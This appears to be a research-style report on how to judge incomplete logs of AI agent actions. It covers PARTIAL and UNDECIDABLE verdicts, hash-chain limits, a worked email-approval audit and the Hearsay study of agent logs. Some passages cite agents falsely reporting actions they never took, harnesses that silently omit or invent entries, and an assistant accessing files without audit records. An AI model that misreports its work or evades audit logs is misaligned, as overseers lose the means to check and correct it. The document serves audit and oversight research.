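# What a PARTIAL verdict should mean when auditing incomplete records of AI agent behavior

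## What an incomplete agent record is and how a verdict can treat it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or making payments. Organisations that run agents usually keep a log of what the agent did, which an auditor, customer or regulator may later use to check whether the agent followed its rules. Often they can tell from the log for some actions but not for others.

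Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds, on the condition that a manager approves each one. The payment provider's statement for March lists 100 refunds. The agent's log shows a manager's approval for 90 of them and has no entries for the other 10. Perhaps the manager approved those 10 and the entries went missing, or perhaps nobody approved them. An auditor may well return the verdict PARTIAL, meaning that the records are enough to judge some of the audited actions but not others. That definition doesn't specify whether the company must now explain the 10 refunds or a customer must show that something was wrong with them. It also doesn't specify whether the auditor can treat the 90 approvals as evidence that the other 10 refunds were probably approved too.

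The auditor knows there were 100 refunds only because the payment provider kept its own list. That list is an independent record, meaning one that the audited party does not write and cannot alter. The audited party is the agent together with the organisation that runs it and controls its log. Without the provider's list, the auditor would have seen 90 entries, all in order, and no sign of a gap, which is any action, field or period that the available records do not let the auditor check.

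### What an agent log holds

The harness, the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (2026) studied sixteen deployed frameworks and found none that also keeps an independent record. There is no standard format yet, but several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of them, the draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), covers session details, messages, tool calls, the model's written reasoning and system events. Msebenzi's *The evidence.\* Family* (2026), an individual draft with no standing as a standard, uses a separate record for each action. For a tool call, the record holds the tool's name, a fingerprint of the arguments and the outcome. Msebenzi also requires records of blocked, refused and failed actions, because a log of successes alone could not show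 that a safeguard had stopped anything.

A log entry can show that an agent acted but omit the details needed to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database, where the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. The paper therefore separately measures how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and how many of the needed fields are present for each.

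Where a recorder sits affects which events it misses. Khare discusses this in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, drawing on the experience of building AgentTrace, an open-source recorder for coding agents. A hook receives only the events that its host program sends, and a proxy captures only the requests that pass through it. The resulting timeline looks complete because it has a beginning and an end.

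### Integrity and completeness

Many designs protect the log with a hash chain. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and in practice any change to the data changes the string. In the system that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i in a standard written form, hᵢ is its hash, SHA-256 is a widely used hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If someone later rewrites entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later entry. A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the private key committed to exactly the bytes in the log. Hashes and signatures protect the log's integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since the harness wrote them,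 but they don't show its completeness, meaning that it holds every event of the relevant kind.

An action that the harness never recorded has no hash, so its absence causes no mismatch. If the newest entries are missing, the rest are still numbered 1 to n, with a smaller n, and every link is intact.

Shaw tested how easily that happens on a decision point, a service that answers each tool call with a decision such as allow or deny and writes every decision into a chain in a database. In one series of five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm writes before the data had reached the disk, then crashed it. Seven answers that the clients had recorded receiving were missing from the chains, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification. With the database set so that the service answered only once the entry was on disk, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 13 kinds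 of fault and 155,946 requests.

So a careful design can prevent accidental gaps in the log, at least on the one laptop that Shaw used. But the result assumes that the operator is honest and that every action passes through the decision point. In the same runs, the chain also held 287 decisions for which the client never got an answer and another 4,548 that reached the client after its two-second limit. An entry in such a log therefore records a decision about an action that may never have happened.

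Some designs add a signed checkpoint that records the number of entries and the last hash. This helps against an outsider who trims the file, but much less against the operator, who also signs the checkpoint. Msebenzi acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can produce any chain and it will verify.

An auditor can detect missing records by comparing the records with a list of what should be there. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) signed a list of 30 simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers before running any of them. When they withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but their verifier compared the chain with the list and returned INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE. Experimenters can write such a list because they decide beforehand which runs to do. Nobody can list in advance the actions of an agent that chooses each step as it goes, so the auditor of a deployed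 agent needs another source, such as the payment provider, for the number of records to expect.

### Why entries go missing

Gaps have six main causes. The harness may never have written the entry, because a process ran outside the recorder or a request bypassed the proxy. It may have written the entry and then lost it, as in Shaw's crashes. Someone with database access may have deleted it. Someone may have redacted it. AgentTrace, for example, removes text that looks like a password or an access key, and Khare admits that it sometimes removes harmless text too. The parties may have agreed on a scope that excludes the action, for instance by limiting the audit to one payment system. Or someone may have altered the entry, so the auditor can see that an entry existed but not what it originally recorded.

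How much the remaining records show depends on whether a gap arose by chance or by someone's choice. Suppose the 10 missing entries in the refund example fell at random among the 100. If one refund broke the rule, the chance that it is among the 10 missing entries is 10 in 100. If two broke it, the chance that both are missing is 10/100 × 9/99, just under 1 per cent, and for three it is less than one in a thousand. On that assumption, the 90 clean refunds are good evidence against a habit of skipping approval and weaker evidence against a single lapse. If somebody chose which 10 entries to remove, the calculation doesn't apply. That person would have removed the violations, so the auditor would see the same 90 clean refunds whether there were ten violations or none.

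Real gaps rarely fall into such neat categories. A crash wipes out the newest entries together, and logging tends to fail when the system is under strain, so even accidental losses are far from a random sample. Accidental losses also often result partly from a decision. PostgreSQL's developers warn against using the faster setting in Shaw's database experiment when a client will rely on the confirmation to act in the outside world. A company that uses it anyway has chosen to risk losing entries, though not which ones. Redaction and limits of scope are always somebody's choice, often an innocent one made for privacy or cost.

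An auditor cannot use the chain alone to tell these causes apart. The remaining chain is shorter but still verifies, whether a crash wiped out the last ten entries or an administrator deleted them before a checkpoint. Evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere, such as the server's crash reports or a copy of the last hash held by an outside party.

### Who loses when a question stays open

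The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when nobody can find out what happened. Suppose the company has promised its customers that a manager approves every refund. If the company has to prove that it kept the promise, it loses because of the 10 missing entries. Those entries don't count against the company if a customer has to prove that some refunds were unapproved.

A default presumption is what people take as true about a gap in the record until someone shows otherwise. An auditor might presume that an unlogged refund had approval, and the company would then not have to do anything until the customer produced contrary evidence, such as a statement from the manager denying the approval. The presumption and the burden of proof can favour different parties. A company may carry the burden for the month as a whole and still benefit from a favourable presumption about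 entries lost during a documented outage.

Engineers face the same choice before an action runs. In the product that Shaw tested, an organisation decides what happens when the decision point gives no answer. If a role "fails closed", the software blocks the call. If it "fails open", the software lets the call go ahead and marks it as having run without a decision. The product fails open by default, so an organisation that never looks at the setting has accepted that some actions will run without a recorded decision, though the marker will make those gaps visible.

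### Four readings of PARTIAL

Readers can take PARTIAL in at least four ways. If it is a weak pass, the customer concludes that the agent did well wherever its behavior could be checked, and pays little attention to the 10 refunds. This reading rewards companies for logging less, because their auditors then have less to object to. If PARTIAL is a soft fail, the gap in the record counts against the company, and a company whose server crashed is judged as harshly as one that deleted entries.

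A PARTIAL verdict can also stand for a mixture, such as 90 settled items and 10 open ones. Each open item is undecidable, meaning the records are consistent with both compliance and violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses UNDECIDABLE in this way, alongside SUPPORTED and CONTRADICTED. Zhu and Chang's verifier keeps such a mixture visible by giving each claim its own verdict. With one receipt missing, it could no longer confirm that the accounts were complete, but it still passed the claim that both groups of buyers and sellers had followed the same protocol. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which covers the records organisations keep of their decisions, calls for an explicit statement of what a record does not establish.

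Finally, PARTIAL can mean that the auditor reached no decision on the month as a whole. The 90 good results then have no effect on the verdict, although nobody doubts them.

No agreed definition of PARTIAL seems to exist as of late 2026, and each one in use belongs to a single product. FARIGATE, a vendor of evidence checks for payments by agents, defines PARTIAL to mean that everything present verified but something "was not established", and adds that a partial result is never a pass. Its two tools apply the label differently. The command-line tool reports PARTIAL by default even when every check on the material succeeded, to remind the user that a stricter option is off. The browser tool reports PASS for the same material and reserves PARTIAL for cases where something present could not be verified, which seems to conflict with the vendor's definition.

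Other projects use "partial" differently. An open proposal for AgentTrace would sort sessions into healthy, partial, unknown and invalid, making "partial" and "unknown" separate states. Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator* uses the word for an unfinished task, such as when an agent finds a flight but fails to book it, rather than for missing evidence. Standards work may eventually produce a common vocabulary, but the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for a working group on agent audit records, still lists the records' data model as something to be written.

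### How current proposals label missing evidence

Several recent proposals omit PARTIAL and give missing evidence its own label. Ardur's *Verifier Contract v0.1* specifies software that checks each of an agent's actions against its declared mission. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) audits whether a record system applies its stated rule for when two records refer to the same thing, but its three verdicts would suit an agent audit just as well. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader called Sauron, which marks an agent's work against a list of criteria. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) adds the question of whether the record came from the hardware and model version that the operator claims.

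| Proposal | Subject of the verdict | Label for missing evidence | What follows from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Msebenzi | A chain of signed records | UNVERIFIABLE (beside VALID and INVALID) | The verifier reports failure, as it does for INVALID, but must keep the two labels apart |
| Ardur | One observed action | insufficient_evidence (beside compliant and violation) | A separate policy decides whether to block the action; the verifier issues a receipt either way |
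| Case | One mechanism in a record system | INDETERMINATE (beside PASS and FAIL) | The mechanism has the standing of one that nobody examined |
| Sanayei and colleagues | One criterion in a grading list | UNMET, with an evidence-missing marker | The criterion counts as not met |
| Sokolov | The action and, separately, the platform | Indeterminate for the action; Expired for stale evidence about the platform | The reader gets a pair of verdicts and decides what to do |

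Case gives the clearest reason for a third verdict. Privacy rules, trade secrets and limits on access often stop an audit from reaching an answer, and if auditors reported these audits together with the passes, a system that nobody can examine would look like one that conforms. The opposite error is to treat insufficient_evidence as a violation, which Ardur's contract forbids. In Ardur's worked example, an agent reads a file of customer data, but the receipt showing who delegated the task is missing. The action might be harmless, and the verdict describes only the state of the evidence. Somebody else must therefore decide what to do. Ardur's format for mission declarations has no field yet for the policy on insufficient evidence, so each organisation has to set and document its own.

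Msebenzi wants to keep INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE separate so that a reader can tell a rewritten record from one whose key the verifier could not reach. But under the draft, a verifier stops at the first failure, and before it tests the signature, it checks whether the entries link up and whether the logged action matches its fingerprint. If either check fails, the verdict is UNVERIFIABLE. A record with a rewritten command or an entry cut from the middle can therefore get the same verdict as one whose key server is down. The verdict also applies to the whole chain, so one broken link makes the sound entries UNVERIFIABLE too.

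Sokolov proposes two verdicts instead of one, which keeps a different pair of problems apart. A log may show a properly authorised action while the hardware evidence contradicts the operator's account of the machine. In that case, Sokolov labels the platform Contested, because there is evidence of a discrepancy, which is worse than an absence of evidence. So far the scheme has had only a small trial on an emulated security chip, with a log that was authorised by design, so the Indeterminate label has not been tested.

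Sauron has no "don't know" verdict. Sanayei and colleagues call UNMET the conservative default for unresolved criteria, and a reader can tell from the marker which failures rest on evidence and which on the lack of it. Defaulting to UNMET makes some sense where verdicts serve as rewards in training, because an agent should not earn a reward for work that nobody can confirm. A third answer would also be of little use in their test, which compares graders with human labels that are all either MET or UNMET and scores every abstention as an error.

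### The 100 refunds under two of these rules

Ardur's contract gives each action its own verdict. If the company has listed the manager's approval as required evidence, 90 refunds are marked compliant and 10 insufficient_evidence, and the auditor may not change those 10 to either of the other verdicts. If the verifier had been running in March with authority to block and a fail-closed policy, it would have stopped the 10 refunds. Under a fail-open policy, it could have let them through and issued a receipt for each, recording that the evidence was insufficient.

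Sauron would grade the month against a criterion such as "a manager approved every refund". A criterion about a whole set needs evidence that covers the whole set, and 10 approvals are missing, so the verdict is UNMET with the marker attached, and the agent fails. Anyone who reads the score without the marker can't distinguish this agent from one known to have issued refunds without the manager's knowledge.

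The outcome reverses if the criterion is worded as a penalty: "the agent issued a refund without approval". Sanayei and colleagues instruct Sauron to count such a criterion as met only when verified evidence shows the bad behaviour. There is no such evidence for the 10 refunds, so the verdict is again UNMET, but now the agent avoids the penalty.

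## A claim about an agent's emails, checked against three records

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a chapter from October 2026, Yue Zhao and colleagues work through an audit in which some of the evidence is missing. They constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example can't show how often real logs fail in these ways. The example is useful because readers can follow every step from the records to the verdict. The chapter also gives short proofs of what incomplete records can and cannot establish.

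A firm runs an agent that reads the folder for one legal matter, summarises it and emails documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify what period it covers, what counts as approval or which records would count as evidence.

### Turning the statement into a checkable claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records the auditor needs and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The four elements are adapted from the conditions that assurance standards set for an accountant to accept an engagement. Logging requirements such as Article 12 of the EU AI Act don't supply these elements, because they don't specify which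 records an auditor would need to decide a particular claim.

The firm's policy, P-7 version 3, covers emails sent outside the firm with an attachment. Each one must fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must list the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval by arguing that people who must confirm every action separately may come to rely on the machine's judgment.

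The auditor asks for three records covering March 2026. The agent writes its own log, which is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the operator holds a checkpoint. The authorization server logs the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

The claim is now that all of the agent's March emails with an attachment to someone outside the firm complied with version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's public statement. For example, it doesn't cover an email in which the agent pasted a confidential document into the body instead of attaching it. A customer who sees only the verdict could easily apply it to the broader statement, so any report of the verdict has to include the wording of the claim.

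The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is SUPPORTED if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one met the policy. It is CONTRADICTED if the required records establish that at least one authentic email in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the claim is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record.

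### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. This establishes what the agent could do, but the configuration contains no record of any email, so the March claim is UNDECIDABLE.

State B adds an email, tx-19, on which all three records agree. The agent's log refers to grant g-5531. The server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email met P-7. The claim about March remains open until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

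In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address in email tx-23. The agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but it contains no grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering the email. So tx-23 violated P-7, and the March claim is CONTRADICTED.

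The click doesn't satisfy P-7, which requires a grant. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an early version of the IETF draft that the case follows, that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They want the agent to turn the click into a request to the authorization server, which could then ask the user for approval through an app on the user's phone. The agent would never handle the user's credentials, and the server would have its own record of the answer. The user in State C may have read the attachment and agreed to send the email, but P-7 would still have failed.

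State D concerns email tx-31. The agent's log contains no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to the other records. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. As with tx-23, no surviving record contains a grant, but here the record that should have held it is gone. The finding is UNDECIDABLE, and Zhao and colleagues add that reporting a violation would be an error, since the grant may have existed. They have the auditor report the lost log as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping, so the firm doesn't get a clean report for that hour.

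In State E, the agent's log passes every signature and hash check and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account, and the server holds no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The email broke the policy only if the agent sent it, because the policy doesn't apply to people. The finding is UNDECIDABLE until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the email.

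For March as a whole, the verdict is CONTRADICTED because of tx-23. March also fits the definition of PARTIAL, because the records are enough to judge some emails but not others. An auditor who reported only PARTIAL would be accurate but would omit the most important finding, that one email broke the rule. A PARTIAL verdict therefore has to list any violation the records establish.

### Why one bad email is enough

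Zhao and colleagues prove their general results in a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. A "world" is a possible history of the month, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns SUPPORTED only when the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only when it is false.

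The first result is a lemma about two worlds with identical records, where the claim is true in the first world and false in the second. The rule uses only the records, so it must return the same verdict in both. SUPPORTED would be wrong in the second world and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be UNDECIDABLE. For example, in the first world the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs them. In the second it also sends email c without a grant and doesn't log it. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees a and b in both worlds.

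A second result, the proposition, covers cases like State C:

1. The records show that the agent sent an email in scope. Nobody in the model invents actions, so the agent did send it.
2. The grant log is complete and the audited party can't alter it, so it would contain any grant that covered the email.
3. It contains none. The email therefore had no grant, and the claim that every email had one is false.

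The missing records could not change that conclusion, because tx-23 would still be an exception even if all the other March emails were in order.

Three corollaries explain why the same records can't show that the claim is true. The first concerns coverage. Suppose the agent could have sent one more email without a grant, left it out of its log, and changed nothing in the independent records. Then for every world in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records in which it is false, so by the lemma no sound rule can return SUPPORTED. That verdict would require evidence that would have revealed such an email, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

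The second corollary is about authorization. If only the audited party records that a person approved an action, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it. The same holds if an independent record shows an approval but omits a detail that the policy requires, such as the recipient. In the example of the 100 refunds, the payment provider's statement shows that the refunds happened, but only the agent's log shows that a manager approved 90 of them. So those 90 approvals aren't proven either, unless the manager also gave them in a system that the agent's team doesn't control.

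The third record concerns integrity. An unlogged email leaves every signature, hash and outside checkpoint intact, so protecting the recorded entries, however well, cannot justify SUPPORTED if coverage is missing. Zhao and colleagues cite a test from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

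These results show that incomplete records can prove that a violation occurred, but not that none did. Because the claim is about every email, one exception refutes it, and proving it requires a complete count. The reverse is true of a claim such as "a person approved at least one email in March", which one good record can prove but no one can refute while records are missing.

Incomplete records can't always contradict a claim. P-7 requires a grant, so to establish a violation the auditor must show that no grant was made, which takes a complete grant log. A ban is easier to enforce with incomplete records. If P-7 had banned all emails to the press, the gateway's entry for tx-23 would have been enough to establish a violation, even if the grant log were incomplete.

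The standard for SUPPORTED is also stricter than most audits need. A sound rule must be right in every possible world, including very unlikely ones, so an auditor who had matched 9,999 of 10,000 emails to grants would have to return UNDECIDABLE. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality, the accountant's idea that some errors are too small to matter. Their proofs rule out certainty, but an auditor may have strong evidence that violations were rare, as with the refund entries that went missing at random.

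### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take and that the independent writers are accurate. These two assumptions need the closest scrutiny. If either fails, the case against SUPPORTED gets stronger, because more histories could then be consistent with the same records. But the proposition may not hold, because an auditor who relies on a false or incomplete record may report a violation that never happened.

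Agents sometimes report actions they didn't take. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misalignment episodes found. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) identifies one mechanism from 469 runs in which proprietary models gave a wrong answer without any tool call taking place. The cause in 462 of those runs was a single output that contained both an action and the model's final answer. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the action could start, and the answer stated the result the model had predicted.

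Many of the models in that study are old, and the harness caused some of the missing tool calls. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 per cent with an interface built for tool calls. Still, an auditor who treated a model's own text as the log would have counted hundreds of actions that never ran. It is safer to rely on entries that the harness writes only after a tool has returned a result.

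People in the audited party can invent entries too. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability, and some of them described colleagues who falsified records.

In the email case, an invented log entry would do limited damage. The gateway independently recorded the delivery of tx-23, so the agent's log is needed only to show that the agent sent the email, rather than a person on the same account. An operator also has little reason to invent a violation. The second corollary already allows for invented approvals, which an operator has more reason to add.

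The accuracy of the independent writer is a bigger worry, because the finding against tx-23 depends on a complete grant log, and large providers lose such logs. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024) reported that a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software lost some of customers' security logs over more than two weeks in September 2024. The affected products included Entra, Microsoft's service for managing sign-ins and access, the kind of service that would issue the grants in the email case. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft described the result as "partially incomplete log data" and said no security compromise was involved. If tx-23 had fallen in such a period, an auditor who didn't know of the loss could have reported a properly approved email as a violation. Microsoft told its customers about that loss, but the AI Incident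 Database's *Incident 1218* records a report that Microsoft 365 Copilot could access files without creating an audit entry until August 2025, and that Microsoft chose not to notify customers.

Zhao and colleagues make the finding in State C conditional on a complete server log, but they don't explain how the auditor would establish that the log is complete. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a partial solution for multi-agent systems. Separate witness programs number the entries on each channel they watch, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. Actions on channels without a witness aren't numbered, so this method can't detect that they are missing.

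Another problem is that all three records come from inside the firm. The identity team exports the grant log, and the IT department exports the gateway's log. Zhao and colleagues count these as independent because other teams run them, which is reasonable if the auditor works for the firm's management and wants to check one team. A customer has more reason to treat the whole firm as the audited party. That customer would have no independent record, so by the first corollary the claim could never be SUPPORTED.

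The method is untested. Zhao and colleagues describe a possible trial in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole records, and count how often auditors reached the correct verdict, including UNDECIDABLE when that was the correct one.

### One missing field can block a whole class of policies

The lost hour in State D left one email unresolved. A badly designed log format can leave far more unresolved, as *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group of authors, shows in a short proposition. Let π be a policy that a machine can check, and let F be the set of fields π requires. If some field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide π, the result is "undecidable", no matter how many events the log contains. The proof takes one step, since the paper defines a decidable policy as one whose required fields all appear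 somewhere in the record. The paper concedes that this isn't a deep result.

P-7 requires the recipient and the attachment's hash. If the log format has no place for the recipient, the auditor can't confirm that any email met the policy, even if no entry is missing. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in the September 2026 successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The successor's seven minimum fields for audit records include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A firm could record exactly those fields and still be unable to show from them that it complied with P-7. If no record captured a field and nothing else preserves it, later analysis can't recover it. Signing an old log also doesn't show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

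The proposition is slightly too strong for violations, though. Suppose the gateway hadn't recorded the hash of the attachment in tx-23. The email would then be undecidable under the proposition, because a required field is missing. But if the complete grant log contained no grant for that press address, the email violated P-7 whatever the attachment was. Records with a missing field can therefore still contradict a claim, just as records with missing entries can.

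### Losing records must not reverse a verdict

The difference between State C and State D suggests a test for any method of auditing incomplete records. If the server's log for tx-23 disappeared, the finding should change from a violation to UNDECIDABLE, never to compliance. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) states this as a general rule for systems in which several agents exchange information. Han's verdicts concern the violation, so "supported" means the records establish a violation, "ruled out" means they exclude one, and "unknown" covers the rest.

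The argument resembles the lemma about identical records. Let W(E) be all the runs of the system that could have produced the evidence E. If someone removes records and leaves E′, every run in W(E) also fits E′, and some further runs may fit it too:

W(E) ⊆ W(E′)

If every run in the larger set broke the rule, so did every run in the smaller set. A definite verdict on the reduced evidence must therefore agree with the verdict on the full evidence. Removing records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but not into its opposite.

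This holds only if the remaining records are unchanged and pass a check for contradictions, and if nobody treats a log as complete once it is missing entries. The last condition matters most in an audit. Suppose someone deleted grant g-5531 from the server's log and the auditor still treated the log as complete. Email tx-19, which met the policy, would then look like a violation, because the auditor would take the missing entry to mean that the grant never existed.

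Han also tested whether a language model follows the rule when it acts as the auditor. The model received packages of records from runs in which Han knew whether a mechanism had broken down. With a generic prompt, it returned a definite verdict on 576 of 768 packages from which Han had removed the decisive evidence. It also reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons between fuller and reduced packages. Two prompts that spelled out the evidence rules produced no reversals. But with those prompts the model returned valid output for only 78 and 67 per cent of the packages, so the result is inconclusive by the study's criteria. All the tests used one family of models.

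The first of the two better prompts gave mixed results on records from a system that other developers had built. The model correctly answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where the decisive record was missing, but it kept its original verdict in just 13 of 28 cases when Han removed only irrelevant records.

Two common readings of PARTIAL break the no-reversal rule. If the verdict is read as a weak pass, losing the grant log turns a proven violation into apparent compliance, and if it's read as a soft fail, the same loss turns proven compliance into an apparent violation. Both readings are wrong as statements about what the agent did, but the rule doesn't settle who should lose when the facts remain unknown. A contract could require the firm to compensate a customer for every email whose approval it can't prove, even though the approval may have been given.

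### Who bears the uncertainty

The choice matters because UNDECIDABLE is a better result for the firm than CONTRADICTED. If the storage migration had also wiped the server's log for tx-23, the auditor could no longer have established a violation. A firm that expects bad findings would then gain from keeping poor records. The separate finding about record-keeping reduces that advantage, because the auditor reports the lost records even when the email's status can't be determined. The size of the reduction depends on the consequences of such a finding, and Zhao and colleagues attach no penalty to it.

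There are reasons to count the missing record for tx-31 against the firm. It ran the server and the migration, and the customer had no way to preserve the grant log. But a person may well have approved the email properly, and the firm would then be treated as if it had ignored its own policy because of a storage fault. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* doesn't settle the matter. It asks its readers to discuss which side the uncertainty should count against when the records don't show what happened, and whether an auditor may ever treat a missing record as a violation.

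## The Hearsay experiment on records written by agent software

The email case from Zhao and colleagues uses invented records, so it can't show how well people or AI models judge a real log. Jiahong Dai and colleagues measured this in *Hearsay*, which they first posted in September 2026 and extended in November. They collected logs from working coding agents, asked readers what had happened in each run, and checked the logs against a second record that the harness hadn't written. They call a log "hearsay" if no source other than its writer can confirm it.

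### Logs with only one writer

Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and quote a file and line for every verdict. The model found no framework that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only audit log, one with a checksum, but the frameworks write all of this themselves. A second model, from another company, also found none. Human annotators checked only other parts of the audit, so this result depends on the two models. The audit also leaves out products such as Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

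To test whether a seal shows that a log is accurate, the team added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made its harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected from the proof that a sealed log can't establish completeness.

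Logs also lose content when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or one with an argument it doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again. The log keeps neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with unmodified SWE-agent, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing: 21 sent in parallel, 14 with a rejected argument and 2 that the team couldn't explain.

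The refused calls never ran, so these logs mostly omit attempts rather than completed actions. That is less serious than an unlogged refund, but an auditor would need those entries to tell whether an agent tried something forbidden. Among 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. They found these only by comparing the logs with the second record, because the logs looked complete and orderly.

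### Labelling evidence by its author

The benchmark has fourteen tasks in which an agent must repair a software bug. Eight use small repositories and synthetic data to recreate failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. The team ran each task twice in each of five harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs.

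Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the logs, one run at a time. With each log they received two files that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes made to the code by the end. They had to list the agent's steps, identify the bug, and say whether the agent had fixed it and whether anyone had altered the log. For each answer they had to quote the passages they relied on.

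A script then looked up every quotation and labelled it by its author. Anything the agent wrote counts as narration. Tool output filed by the harness and the two outside files count as corroborated, but only material from outside the harness also counts as witnessed. For example, one log contains tool output listing a test file as unchanged, which is corroborated, followed by the agent's statement that all checks pass, which is narration.

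"Corroborated" is a generous label because a harness can misreport what a tool returned. Five people checked the labels on 100 quotations and agreed with 82. Of the other 18, they changed seven from "corroborated" to narration and only one from narration to "corroborated", so the real shares of corroborated passages may be slightly lower than the script's.

### Right answers, overrated evidence

The models also labelled their own quotations, which lets a reader compare how well supported they thought their answers were with what the script found. These are the results for the first 140 runs:

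| Reader | Named the bug, with the log | Named the bug, from the final code alone | Quotations corroborated, by the script | Quotations corroborated, by the reader's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 17% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 14% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 3% | 48% | 94% |

The log clearly helps readers identify the bug, though the two outside files account for some of the improvement. With only those files, Sonnet named the bug in 64 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 39 per cent. Five human readers, who each read one log per task, named it in 11 of 14 tasks by majority vote. These rates depend on who grades the answers. The table reports the majority verdict of three grader models, and the strictest alone would have given 72, 49 and 59 per cent.

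Naming a bug is also easier than auditing. The readers were never asked whether the agent had broken a rule, and they were much worse at reconstructing the run than at naming the bug. Their median reconstruction covered only 33 to 40 per cent of the actions on the task's files, although most of the steps they listed had happened.

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues registered a prediction that Sonnet's gap would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. An auditor who asks a model how much of its finding rests on more than the agent's word should therefore expect the answer to be too high. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from outside the harness, but that figure is weaker evidence about the readers, because the experiment gave them only two files from outside it.

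### Noticing an altered log

For the third question, the team took 115 logs from the first set and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations over five rounds until Sonnet, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one in 57.5 per cent of cases, which isn't significantly better than chance. DeepSeek did so in 61 per cent of cases, which is still significantly better than chance. Each reader then saw a single version and judged whether it was genuine. Twenty people did the same, with three verdicts on every version.

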